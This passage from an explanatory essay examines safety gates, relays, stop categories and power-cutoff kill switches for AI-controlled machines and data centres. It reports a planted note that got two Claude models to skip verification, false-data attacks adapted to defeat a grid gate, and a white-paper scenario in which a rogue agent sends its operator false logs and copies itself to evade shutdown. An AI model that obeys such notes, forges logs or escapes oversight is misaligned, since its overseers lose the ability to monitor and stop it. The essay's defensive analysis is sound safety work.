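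With genuine data, the gate approved only 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of the safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who controls the solar installations' reports and can make the false values consistent with each other. The estimated voltages were too low, the statistical tests usually detected no errors, and the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The agent and the gate agreed because both relied on the same false information. This is a common-cause failure, even though the gate is separate software with rules that the agent can't change.

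Xia's alternative adds readings from four smart meters, which reach the operator by a different route. The gate picks the meters where the request would raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each measured voltage and rejects the request if any total is over the limit. If the request passes, the gate carries out a quarter or half of it as a trial and checks that the voltage rises about as much as predicted.

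This gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests during the attack, and none of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point. But it also rejected more safe requests than the ordinary gate:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 95% | 3% |
| Shared data, 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
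| Shared data, 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The 22% figure comes from requests that were all within 1% of the limit, and most of the rejected ones were in the half of that range nearest the limit. Xia expects the meter check to reject almost no requests farther away. Rejected requests go to a human operator, so a rejection wastes some solar power and takes some of the operator's time. A safety margin on the shared data is a much worse tradeoff, because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it.

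Adding meters helps only up to a point. With 16 readings, the gate approved only 0.2% of the unsafe requests but rejected 37% of the safe ones, because each extra reading is one more that a small meter error can push over the limit.

Xia also tried feeding the same four readings into the operator's estimate along with its other inputs. With both gates set to reject about the same share of safe requests, this version approved 32% of the unsafe ones, compared with 8% for the gate that checked the readings directly. The estimate gave the true readings no special weight and averaged them with the false ones.

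### Attacks adapted to the gate

These results came from false data designed to deceive the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker design false data for each gate in turn, and 87% of unsafe requests got past the independent gate. It was vulnerable because, although it measured the voltage independently, it still used the solar installations' own reports to predict how much the voltage would rise.

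Xia changed the gate to predict from the operator's export limits, which the attacker couldn't falsify. The adapted attack got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for the original attack on the same new set of requests. The gate that blended the readings approved 78% under an attack adapted to it.

So 3.1% is too optimistic for a determined attacker, and 20% may also be, since Xia's attacker chose from a limited set of methods. Still, only 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point got through.

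Mistakes in the operator's records were also hard to catch. Feeders of this kind have three live wires, or phases, each with its own voltage. When the records put a solar installation on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The smart meters had their own sensors, but the operator used the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter was on.

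### Did the language models need a gate?

Xia also tested three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) as the agent and gave them access to the smart meters. They did better than Xia had predicted. Without a gate, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of the trials. Across 174 unsafe requests with false solar data, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out all 174.

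But when a planted note said that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus ignored the note. When Xia applied the independent gate to the models' decisions, it removed seven violations across all trials and added none.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce the number of violations, because nearly all the remaining ones resulted from errors in the gate itself.

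This weakens the case for using a gate to make up for careless models, at least when the models are this good. The better argument is that a compulsory gate checks every time, even though a planted sentence can stop the model from checking. The evidence is fairly limited, with 50 cases per condition and one family of models.

### How relays get their evidence

A relay with its own current and voltage transformers already has the kind of evidence that Xia had to add to the gate. False data from a vendor's cloud doesn't change the current in the relay's wires, and the relay doesn't average its measurement with the control system's estimate.

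A relay also depends on the records, though. An engineer who believed the optimistic 100-megawatt rating would probably set the line's overload protection too high as well. And a relay that gets its measurements over a shared network, as in some digital substations, can be fed false data just as the gate can.

A gate and a relay complement each other because the gate can reject a bad switching command before it takes effect, while the relay responds to what actually happens. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which is fast enough to relax an export limit but too slow to stop a robot arm.

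### Checking evidence and authority in a plant

Chemical plants need rules about more than power flows. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test language models that advise plant operators. The test evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model may diagnose a cooling fault correctly and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow meter or exceeds the model's authority.

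Fixed rules check five things: whether the proposal is complete, whether valid evidence supports it, whether it addresses the hazard, whether the plant's procedures and the model's authority permit it, and whether its predicted physical effects are acceptable. A proposal that fails any check gets no overall score, so an excellent explanation can't make up for a forbidden action. Holding, verifying or escalating to a person can be the correct answer. The model's authority can shrink when conditions get worse, but a request in the model's output can't expand it.

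The first release, in August 2026, covers a reactor and a distillation column, and doesn't yet include results for any model. It is an offline test and doesn't control a plant. Someone still has to write the rules for each plant, and Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or wrong limits can produce misleading verdicts.

### Learned controllers already at work

Experience with real machines is less complete than the simulations, because reports tend to concentrate on how well the controller did its job.

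In 2018 Google and its AI lab DeepMind described a machine-learning system that adjusted the cooling in Google data centres every five minutes. The local control system checked each action against the operators' limits before carrying it out, and the operators could return to conventional control at any time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doubts that anyone has publicly confirmed that this system used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It does accept later experiments in two commercial buildings as reinforcement learning. In those experiments, the model could choose only actions that it predicted would stay within the limits by some margin, and the building's existing controller took over if there were none. This is close to Simplex, except that the check depends on the model's own predictions.

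Newer systems often correct a bad command instead of rejecting it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes replacing a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If the supply air limit is 27 °C and the model commands 29 °C, the equipment receives 27 °C. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting actions afterwards, together with training on examples of good control, prevented far more overheating than penalties during training did. But silent correction has the same drawback as the Therac-20's fuses, since a controller could command 29 °C every night without anyone finding out. Operators should at least log the corrections.

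*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who reported energy savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. Those savings don't show how often a limit had to overrule the controller. Industrial chillers also have built-in cut-outs, such as one for high refrigerant pressure, that act regardless of what the AI commands.

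**Fusion plasma.** A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. Researchers first reported a learned controller for the magnets of a real tokamak in 2022, on a machine in Switzerland. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes one for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. That controller turns raw magnetic measurements into commands and runs inside the machine's existing control system. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a demonstration on Britain's MAST Upgrade, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work on Chinese and South Korean machines.

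Instabilities in a tokamak's plasma can grow within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to intervene. Tokamaks typically have fixed protection that ends the experiment when a quantity such as the current in a magnet coil crosses a limit. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often learned controllers trigger this protection.

At CERN, a learned controller has been tuning the Proton Synchrotron, a particle accelerator, without an operator's help since March 2025. The machine splits bunches of protons before they go on to the Large Hadron Collider. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) reports that the controller acts only when the bunches become too uneven, and can change a voltage by at most 2% per step. Over three months of operation, it restored the beam's quality in fewer than ten steps each time, and often in one. The thresholds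 and step sizes are part of the controller, so they aren't a separate trip layer, and the results cover beam quality, not trips.

The best record of trips comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) describe 12 days of tests on a cyclotron, an accelerator in which protons spiral outwards. The model adjusted 14 settings, including the currents in the magnet coils. Besides the machine's standard protection, the researchers added interlocks that acted when:

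- a measurement of the beam's timing became invalid or went out of range,
- too many protons were hitting the machine, or the loss reading was undefined, or
- the current of the outgoing beam differed by more than 20% from its normal value.

The system first responded by going back to roughly the last settings that had worked. If that didn't help in time, it took control away from the model until the beam had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

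During training, the interlocks acted 88 times across five configurations (21, 12, 51, 0 and 4), and only 7 of these came after the model had learned the task. Human operators had set off 13 interlocks while switching between the same configurations, but they were tuning at full current. The model trained at a hundredth of that current, so a stray beam would do much less harm.

The model also received a large penalty each time an interlock tripped in training. This could have taught it to stay just inside the limits, like the controller that loads a feeder to just below the relay's pickup. That doesn't seem to have happened, because in several configurations the beam losses fell to around a hundredth of their earlier level, far below the warning threshold. A low trip count alone wouldn't have ruled it out. The added interlocks were not fully independent of the model, since most of the readings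 that could trigger them were also the model's inputs.

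## Is it safe to cut the power to a machine?

A relay can only disconnect equipment, so it prevents harm only where the equipment is safer disconnected. This is usually true of a short-circuited cable, but electrical engineers have long made exceptions for cases where it isn't. IEC 60364, the international standard for wiring in buildings, lets designers leave out overload protection where an unexpected disconnection could be dangerous. Its examples include fire-fighting equipment, which should keep working even if it overheats, and the electromagnets that cranes use to lift scrap metal. Another example is the wiring from current transformers, which relays depend on, because opening such a circuit under load can produce a dangerously high voltage.

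Many of the machines that AI models now control belong on a list like this.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*:

| Category | Power to the motors | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | A conveyor carrying boxes, which friction stops almost immediately |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | A heavy roller in a printing press |
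| 2 | On throughout, including after the stop | An arm holding a windscreen in place while a worker inspects it |

Suppose the roller has a mass of 500 kilograms and a radius of half a metre, and its surface moves at 10 metres per second. If a category 0 stop cuts the power and only light friction (10 newton-metres of torque) slows the roller, it keeps turning for about two minutes. If the motor stays powered and brakes the roller with 300 newton-metres, it stops in about 4 seconds, which is much safer for someone whose sleeve is caught in the press.

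In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered to hold the machine still, so a fault in the controller could make it move again. IEC 60204-1 therefore requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1. A protective relay that opens a motor's breaker performs a category 0 stop, whatever the machine is doing.

### Robots that fall

A walking robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a 1.7-metre robot lost power and toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. If its knees gave way, it would land more slowly. Either way, the fall would take about a second, leaving a bystander very little time to move.

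Agility Robotics ran into this problem with its humanoid robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third version had only a remote emergency stop for this kind of protection. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if communication between the two failed. Stopping when the safety signal disappears is good design for a conveyor, but it created a new hazard on Digit.

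Agility later added an onboard safety controller to intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller is rated at performance level d. Under the standard that defines these levels, that means one dangerous failure in about 110 to 1,100 years of continuous operation. The rating applies to the safety functions and isn't a guarantee that Digit will never fall.

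Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, monitors its surroundings for people and responds by moving away, stopping or sitting down. Sitting is sensible because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall if it then loses power. However, Agility says the monitoring relies on "proprietary AI algorithms", so a technician can't test it against a published rule, the way they can test a relay against its trip curve.

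### Loads, reactions and patients

If a hoist without a brake loses power while holding an engine block 4 metres up, the block will hit the floor in 0.9 seconds. An arm with an electromagnet or a suction gripper can drop its load when the power is cut, even if the arm itself stays still. The trip layer has to stop the arm's motors and keep the gripper on, which a single main breaker can't do.

Some chemical processes become more dangerous in the minutes after their power is cut. In the heated tank described earlier, cutting the heater's power was safe. Suppose instead that the tank holds 5,000 kilograms of a mixture whose reaction produces 200 kilowatts of heat, and that a pump circulates cooling water to hold it at 80 °C. If a trip cuts all the power, the pump stops and the mixture warms by about 1 °C per minute at first. Many reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming,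 so the warming speeds up. After about 15 minutes, the mixture reaches 150 °C and starts to decompose.

Nuclear fuel also keeps producing heat after a reactor trips, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. In March 2011 the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down correctly when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, the cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

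Life support is the least able to tolerate interruption. If an AI model adjusts the pressure and rate of a patient's ventilator, cutting the ventilator's power to stop the model could kill the patient within minutes. A trip layer could instead disconnect the model from the settings, sound an alarm and leave the ventilator running at a fixed rate that a doctor chose. For infusion pumps, the decision depends on the drug. Many drugs can be interrupted for an hour, but one that maintains a patient's blood pressure may wear off in minutes.

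In the last two cases, removing the AI model's control makes more sense than cutting the machine's power. The trip layer then needs a simpler controller that can take over, as in the Simplex design.

### What the robot standards cover

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025) doesn't apply to medical robots, consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover the hospital robot with the wrong tablets or the kitchen robot with the knife.

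ISO 10218 has long required an emergency stop of category 0 or 1. It also calls for a way to move the joints without motor power, so that colleagues can free someone pinned by a stopped arm. These rules suit an arm bolted to the floor, but they don't keep a robot that has to balance from falling when it loses power.

According to the proposal for a new standard that ISO circulated to its national members, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless factory trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories. Companies were already using balancing robots when the proposal was written.

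The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's project record. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. A wider vote normally follows before publication, so factories probably won't have a finished standard before 2027. It won't cover homes, hospitals and other public places, or dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid. A second part is to cover how companies fit the robots into a workplace.

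*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies covered physical safety, including ways to handle falls and hardware failures, and fewer covered standards. A company using humanoids today has to decide for itself what counts as a safe stop.

### When disconnecting equipment disturbs the grid

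A machine can reach a safe state and still cause trouble for everything connected to it. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia protected themselves by switching to backup power, which caused the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load mentioned earlier.

According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line, and relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Reclosing equipment at both ends then reconnected the line several times to test it, but the fault was permanent, so each test caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25% and 40% of normal. Together the dips lasted about a third of a second.

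Data centres have *uninterruptible power supplies*, which take over when the grid's voltage dips. Battery-powered ones usually return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Others use a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and someone typically has to switch the load back by hand.

Some of the data centres also counted voltage dips. In a typical scheme, three dips within a minute switch the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

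The grid coped, although its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage climbed to 7% above normal, so operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. Both kinds of automatic equipment had worked as their owners intended, but the repeated reclosing caused the voltage dips that the counters recorded.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., a line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop 2,970 megawatts of load. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to drop 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4%. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes.

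The first group's disconnection caused the second group to disconnect, as happened with power plants in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Anyone deliberately cutting power to AI computers would have to plan for the same effect.

### NERC's alert on computational loads

On 4 May, eleven weeks before the 2026 event, NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was only the third Level 3 alert in the organization's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). *Computational loads* include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres.

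An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that the reductions happen within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. The May alert asks grid companies to take seven actions:

1. Collect data for modelling each facility, including its backup power settings and the voltages at which it disconnects and reconnects.
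2. Study which faults could remove enough computational load to endanger the grid.
3. Require a new study when a facility grows, changes its electrical settings or takes on a very different use, such as AI training instead of cryptocurrency mining.
4. Test facilities when they are connected, where possible at full load, at no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid side that could cut off these loads after an ordinary fault, and work with customers to keep facilities connected as far as their equipment allows.
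6. Install recorders that capture how the facilities behave during disturbances.
7. Set up communications through which grid operators can give the facilities instructions.

The third action would be useful for any trip layer. A data centre can change how it responds to a fault just by editing a setting, which makes the grid company's old study wrong.

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August, but the actions in it aren't mandatory and they face no penalty for ignoring them. The alert wasn't sent to the data centres, which were not subject to NERC's standards.

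In July 2026 FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the version put to a final industry ballot in October would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

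Grid operators most want *ride-through*, meaning that a facility stays connected during a brief disturbance. NERC (2026) lists ride-through as a high priority, but PJM doesn't expect NERC's minimum requirements until 2027. PJM (2026) has proposed its own requirements for existing and future facilities.

A small machine can ride through power dips with little stored energy. A robot that draws 1 kilowatt would have needed at most about 340 joules to get through all six dips in 2024, roughly the energy it takes to lift a 23-kilogram box 1.5 metres. Without that energy, a trip circuit designed to stop the robot whenever the circuit loses power could have stopped it six times.

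### Brakes and valves that need no power

The simplest way to keep a raised load from falling is a brake that a spring pushes shut and an electromagnet holds open. When the power goes off, the spring closes the brake and stops the load without needing a sensor, program or battery.

If the brake takes a tenth of a second to grip, a freely hanging load still falls about 5 centimetres and reaches 1 metre per second. The trip layer can avoid this by switching off the brake's electromagnet first and the motor a tenth of a second later. This arrangement adds one timer and brake linings that wear and need testing. The brake also needs a manual release in case it holds the machine against someone.

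Brakes don't help a humanoid much. Locking all its joints in the middle of a step would leave a statue standing on one foot.

Valves can work in a similar way. In the tank with the self-heating mixture, one spring could close the valve that admits fresh chemicals and another could open a pipe from a water tank on the roof. The water would flow down by gravity and provide some cooling even if every pump stopped. This adds little to the trip layer, but engineers must choose one position for each valve in advance, and that position has to be acceptable in every situation where the power might fail.

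### Shutting down in stages

A *staged shutdown* brings the machine to a safer position before cutting the power, as in a category 1 stop. The danger is that the machine still has power during the delay, and a faulty AI controller may not carry out a stop command from the trip layer. In half a second, an arm accelerating from rest at 5 metres per second squared can travel about 60 centimetres.

The motor's drive electronics can stop an arm or a roller. When a separate safety circuit sends a signal, many industrial drives slow the motor regardless of the controller's commands and then remove its torque. Some also monitor the braking and remove the torque immediately if the motor isn't slowing properly. The trip layer then depends on software in the drive, but that software has a narrow task that engineers can test.

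A walking robot is harder to stop safely because its joints have to move together to keep it balanced. The trip layer needs a second balance controller with its own tilt sensor, or it has to rely on the controller that may have failed.

The extra parts make the stop more likely to fail. Suppose each part fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. Cutting the power takes a logic unit and a switch, so it fails about 1 time in 500. Making the machine sit down also takes a tilt sensor, a backup supply and 12 working leg joints, for a total of 16 parts, so it fails about 1 time in 63.

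But a failed attempt to sit need not be worse than an immediate power cut. If a separate timer opens the switch after three seconds whatever the balance controller does, a robot that hasn't sat down by then falls, as it would have in a category 0 stop. The staged design keeps most of the simple trip's reliability, as long as neither controller can restart the timer. However, the robot stays powered for three more seconds, which may be too long if it is already hurting someone. A designer might want a second trip that cuts power immediately when force is high, and would then have to choose which dangers justify a fall.

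Plants with no safe unpowered state can't use a power cut as the last stage. They need equipment that keeps running, such as two cooling pumps on separate supplies, placed so that one flood, like the one at Fukushima, can't disable both.

Someone also has to check that the stop works wherever the machine is at the time. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) warns that stopping a physical action midway can create risks, and recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. Random testing can take many tries to find a brief danger. If stopping is hazardous during 1 second of a 50-second task, engineers need about 150 tests for a 95% chance of hitting that second at least once.

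### Stored energy

A controlled stop needs energy even when the main supply has failed. Springs, compressed air, batteries, capacitors and flywheels can all provide it.

Suppose a humanoid needs 500 watts for three seconds to sit down, or 1,500 joules. A 3-farad capacitor bank charged to 48 volts can deliver this before its voltage falls to 36. The bank gives the trip layer another component that ages and a circuit to check its charge. The trip layer must also control this second source of power, since opening the battery switch no longer stops the robot at once. Keeping the bank small limits the energy a faulty controller can misuse. Technicians need a way to discharge it before they reach into the machine.

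### Manual reset

A lockout that only a person can reset, like the traditional lockout relays on the grid, keeps the controller from restarting the machine after a stop. Resetting the lockout shouldn't start the machine, so operators also need a separate start command. This adds little hardware and doesn't make the stop less reliable.

Resetting machines after a power cut takes people's time, as the data centres found in 2024. If a voltage dip locks out 1,000 robots and each takes ten minutes to inspect and reset, the work takes 167 hours. The owner will be tempted to install a remote reset, which a capable controller might learn to use. Restarting all the machines together can also disturb the grid, and NERC advises operators to agree with large customers on how fast their load may return.

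A designer could let machines restart automatically after a voltage dip but require a manual reset after excessive force or speed. This would avoid many pointless resets, but the trip layer would have to classify the cause of each stop correctly, which the Therac-25's software failed to do in Tyler.

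## Could breakers cut power to the AI's own computers?

After a breaker cuts power to a robot, the AI model that controlled it keeps running, usually on computers in a data centre. The model can still send commands to other machines, or do harm without them, such as by breaking into a hospital's network. Someone might then want to cut power to those computers too, but that is much harder.

A robot is in one known place and usually has one power supply, so opening that supply's breaker stops it no matter which model sends the commands or where that model runs. A model is harder to stop this way because it is a set of files, and any number of suitable computers can run a copy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that very powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single place to cut the power.

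Whether cutting the power would work depends largely on how far the AI has spread. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", because someone can just unplug a cable. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, but that a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible. RAND has also studied options for that case, including setting off nuclear warheads in space to create electromagnetic pulses, destroying the internet, and sending other AI systems after the rogue one. The newsletter Import AI (2025) concluded that these would do enormous collateral damage and might not work.

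### A ladder with the power cut at the end

Between one unplugged cable and nuclear war there is a middle range, which Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine in a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder:

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
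| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut its network access and credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
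| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one path, or the legal powers don't fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The power cut comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It is needed only if the other responses fail, which Colgan and colleagues say could happen for four reasons: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the agent may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

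A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. That would be a common-cause failure, like a fault in the heated tank's shared thermometer.

In the white paper's main scenario, which is fairly modest, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a *colocation* data centre, which houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down because it doesn't control the adapted model or the hardware.

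Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly in such a case. If the companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away. By the time a court ruled, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

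The legal obstacles matter most in moderate emergencies, because officials facing a threat to civilization might ignore them. Congress could also remove them by changing the law, but that wouldn't solve the physical problems. Because of one such problem, Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves on other computers. They write that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have trained the model.

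### The utility's breaker is in the wrong place

Suppose the officials have found the right building and have a court order, and the utility opens the breaker on the line to the site. The site's backup power takes over, as it did at the data centres in Virginia, and the model keeps running.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US government relies on this ability. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). On-site tanks often hold fuel for a day or more, and trucks can refill them.

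Some new sites won't have a utility breaker. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data centre in West Texas that would not connect to the grid, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2 gigawatts 30 miles away.

A breaker that stops the computers therefore has to sit between them and every source of power, including the batteries. This is quite feasible, since many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button that also disconnects the batteries, mainly to protect firefighters. But the button is inside the building and belongs to the operator, which puts it on step 4 of the ladder. An outside authority would need either the operator's cooperation or its own breaker on someone else's property.

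Texas has come closest to the second arrangement, though for a different purpose. Under Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, the state's grid operator can remotely disconnect data centres and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress. People call this power a "kill switch", according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law firm Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* says the mandatory cuts apply to non-critical customers who connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. A House committee's version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) required the disconnection equipment to be in place before such a customer could connect.

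The law shows that a state can require remotely operated disconnection as a condition of service. But it is meant to reduce demand on the grid, and a data centre can do that just as well by switching to diesel as by shutting down. Utility Dive reports that the law also sets up a voluntary programme in which customers of 75 megawatts or more can either use less power or switch to backup generation. Using less power might help stop an AI system, but switching to backup generation would not, because the computers would keep running.

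### What the federal bills would require

The best-known federal proposal works on the software. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers to be able to:

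- stop a model from producing output,
- end users' access to it, or suspend particular accounts, and
- shut it down.

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them and offer them to others. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

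Serious incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction and hiding from a monitor, so the government could act before anyone dies.

The bill does not require anyone to cut electrical power. The German broadcaster DW describes the switch as technical processes that a company would disable or slow down, rather than a physical device. That is sensible when the developer still controls the model, because it can stop the model without disturbing anything else in the building. In the white paper's scenario, though, the developer has no control over the adapted agent. A mid-sized firm controls it, and that firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect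 how to carry out the decision.

In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Hall reported that it was still in committee in mid-September, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, and Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act.

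Moran, a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says AI should keep advancing but people must keep the ability to control what they build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. But the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

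If hospitals and utilities depend on one model, an attacker's forged shutdown order or an official's mistaken one can interrupt all of them at once. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and suggests moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Switching would help only if customers had tested the replacement beforehand.

### Matching the switch to the incident

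Cutting power to a building is a crude way to stop one program, because in a colocation centre it would also shut down the other tenants, who may include the hospitals the agent is attacking. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the alternatives and divides the possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. The owner of each level has the technical ability to act, and may not be the company that made the model.

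Each level also has narrow and broad options. A network company can block one internet address or many, and an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require more coordination and several broad measures at once.

Before choosing a response, people need to know where the incident comes from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls it and how to reach them. Afterwards they must check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants. This comparison makes AI kill switches look better than they are, because safety instrumented systems act directly on a sensor reading, while the people responding to an AI incident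 would have to investigate first.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies that don't set the right policies in advance "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Vermeer sees incentives as a more basic problem, because shutting down a popular system costs money and helps competitors. A company may therefore hesitate even when the switch is trivial to build.

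### What would trip the breaker?

An automatic breaker would avoid the hesitation, but it needs something to measure. Measuring current wouldn't work because, as with the chlorine valve in its everyday position, the harm leaves no electrical trace. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 AI chips that draw 1 kilowatt each, or 50 megawatts in total, and a harmful agent runs on 200 of them. The agent accounts for 0.4% of the chips' load, and those 200 chips could draw the same power while translating recipes.

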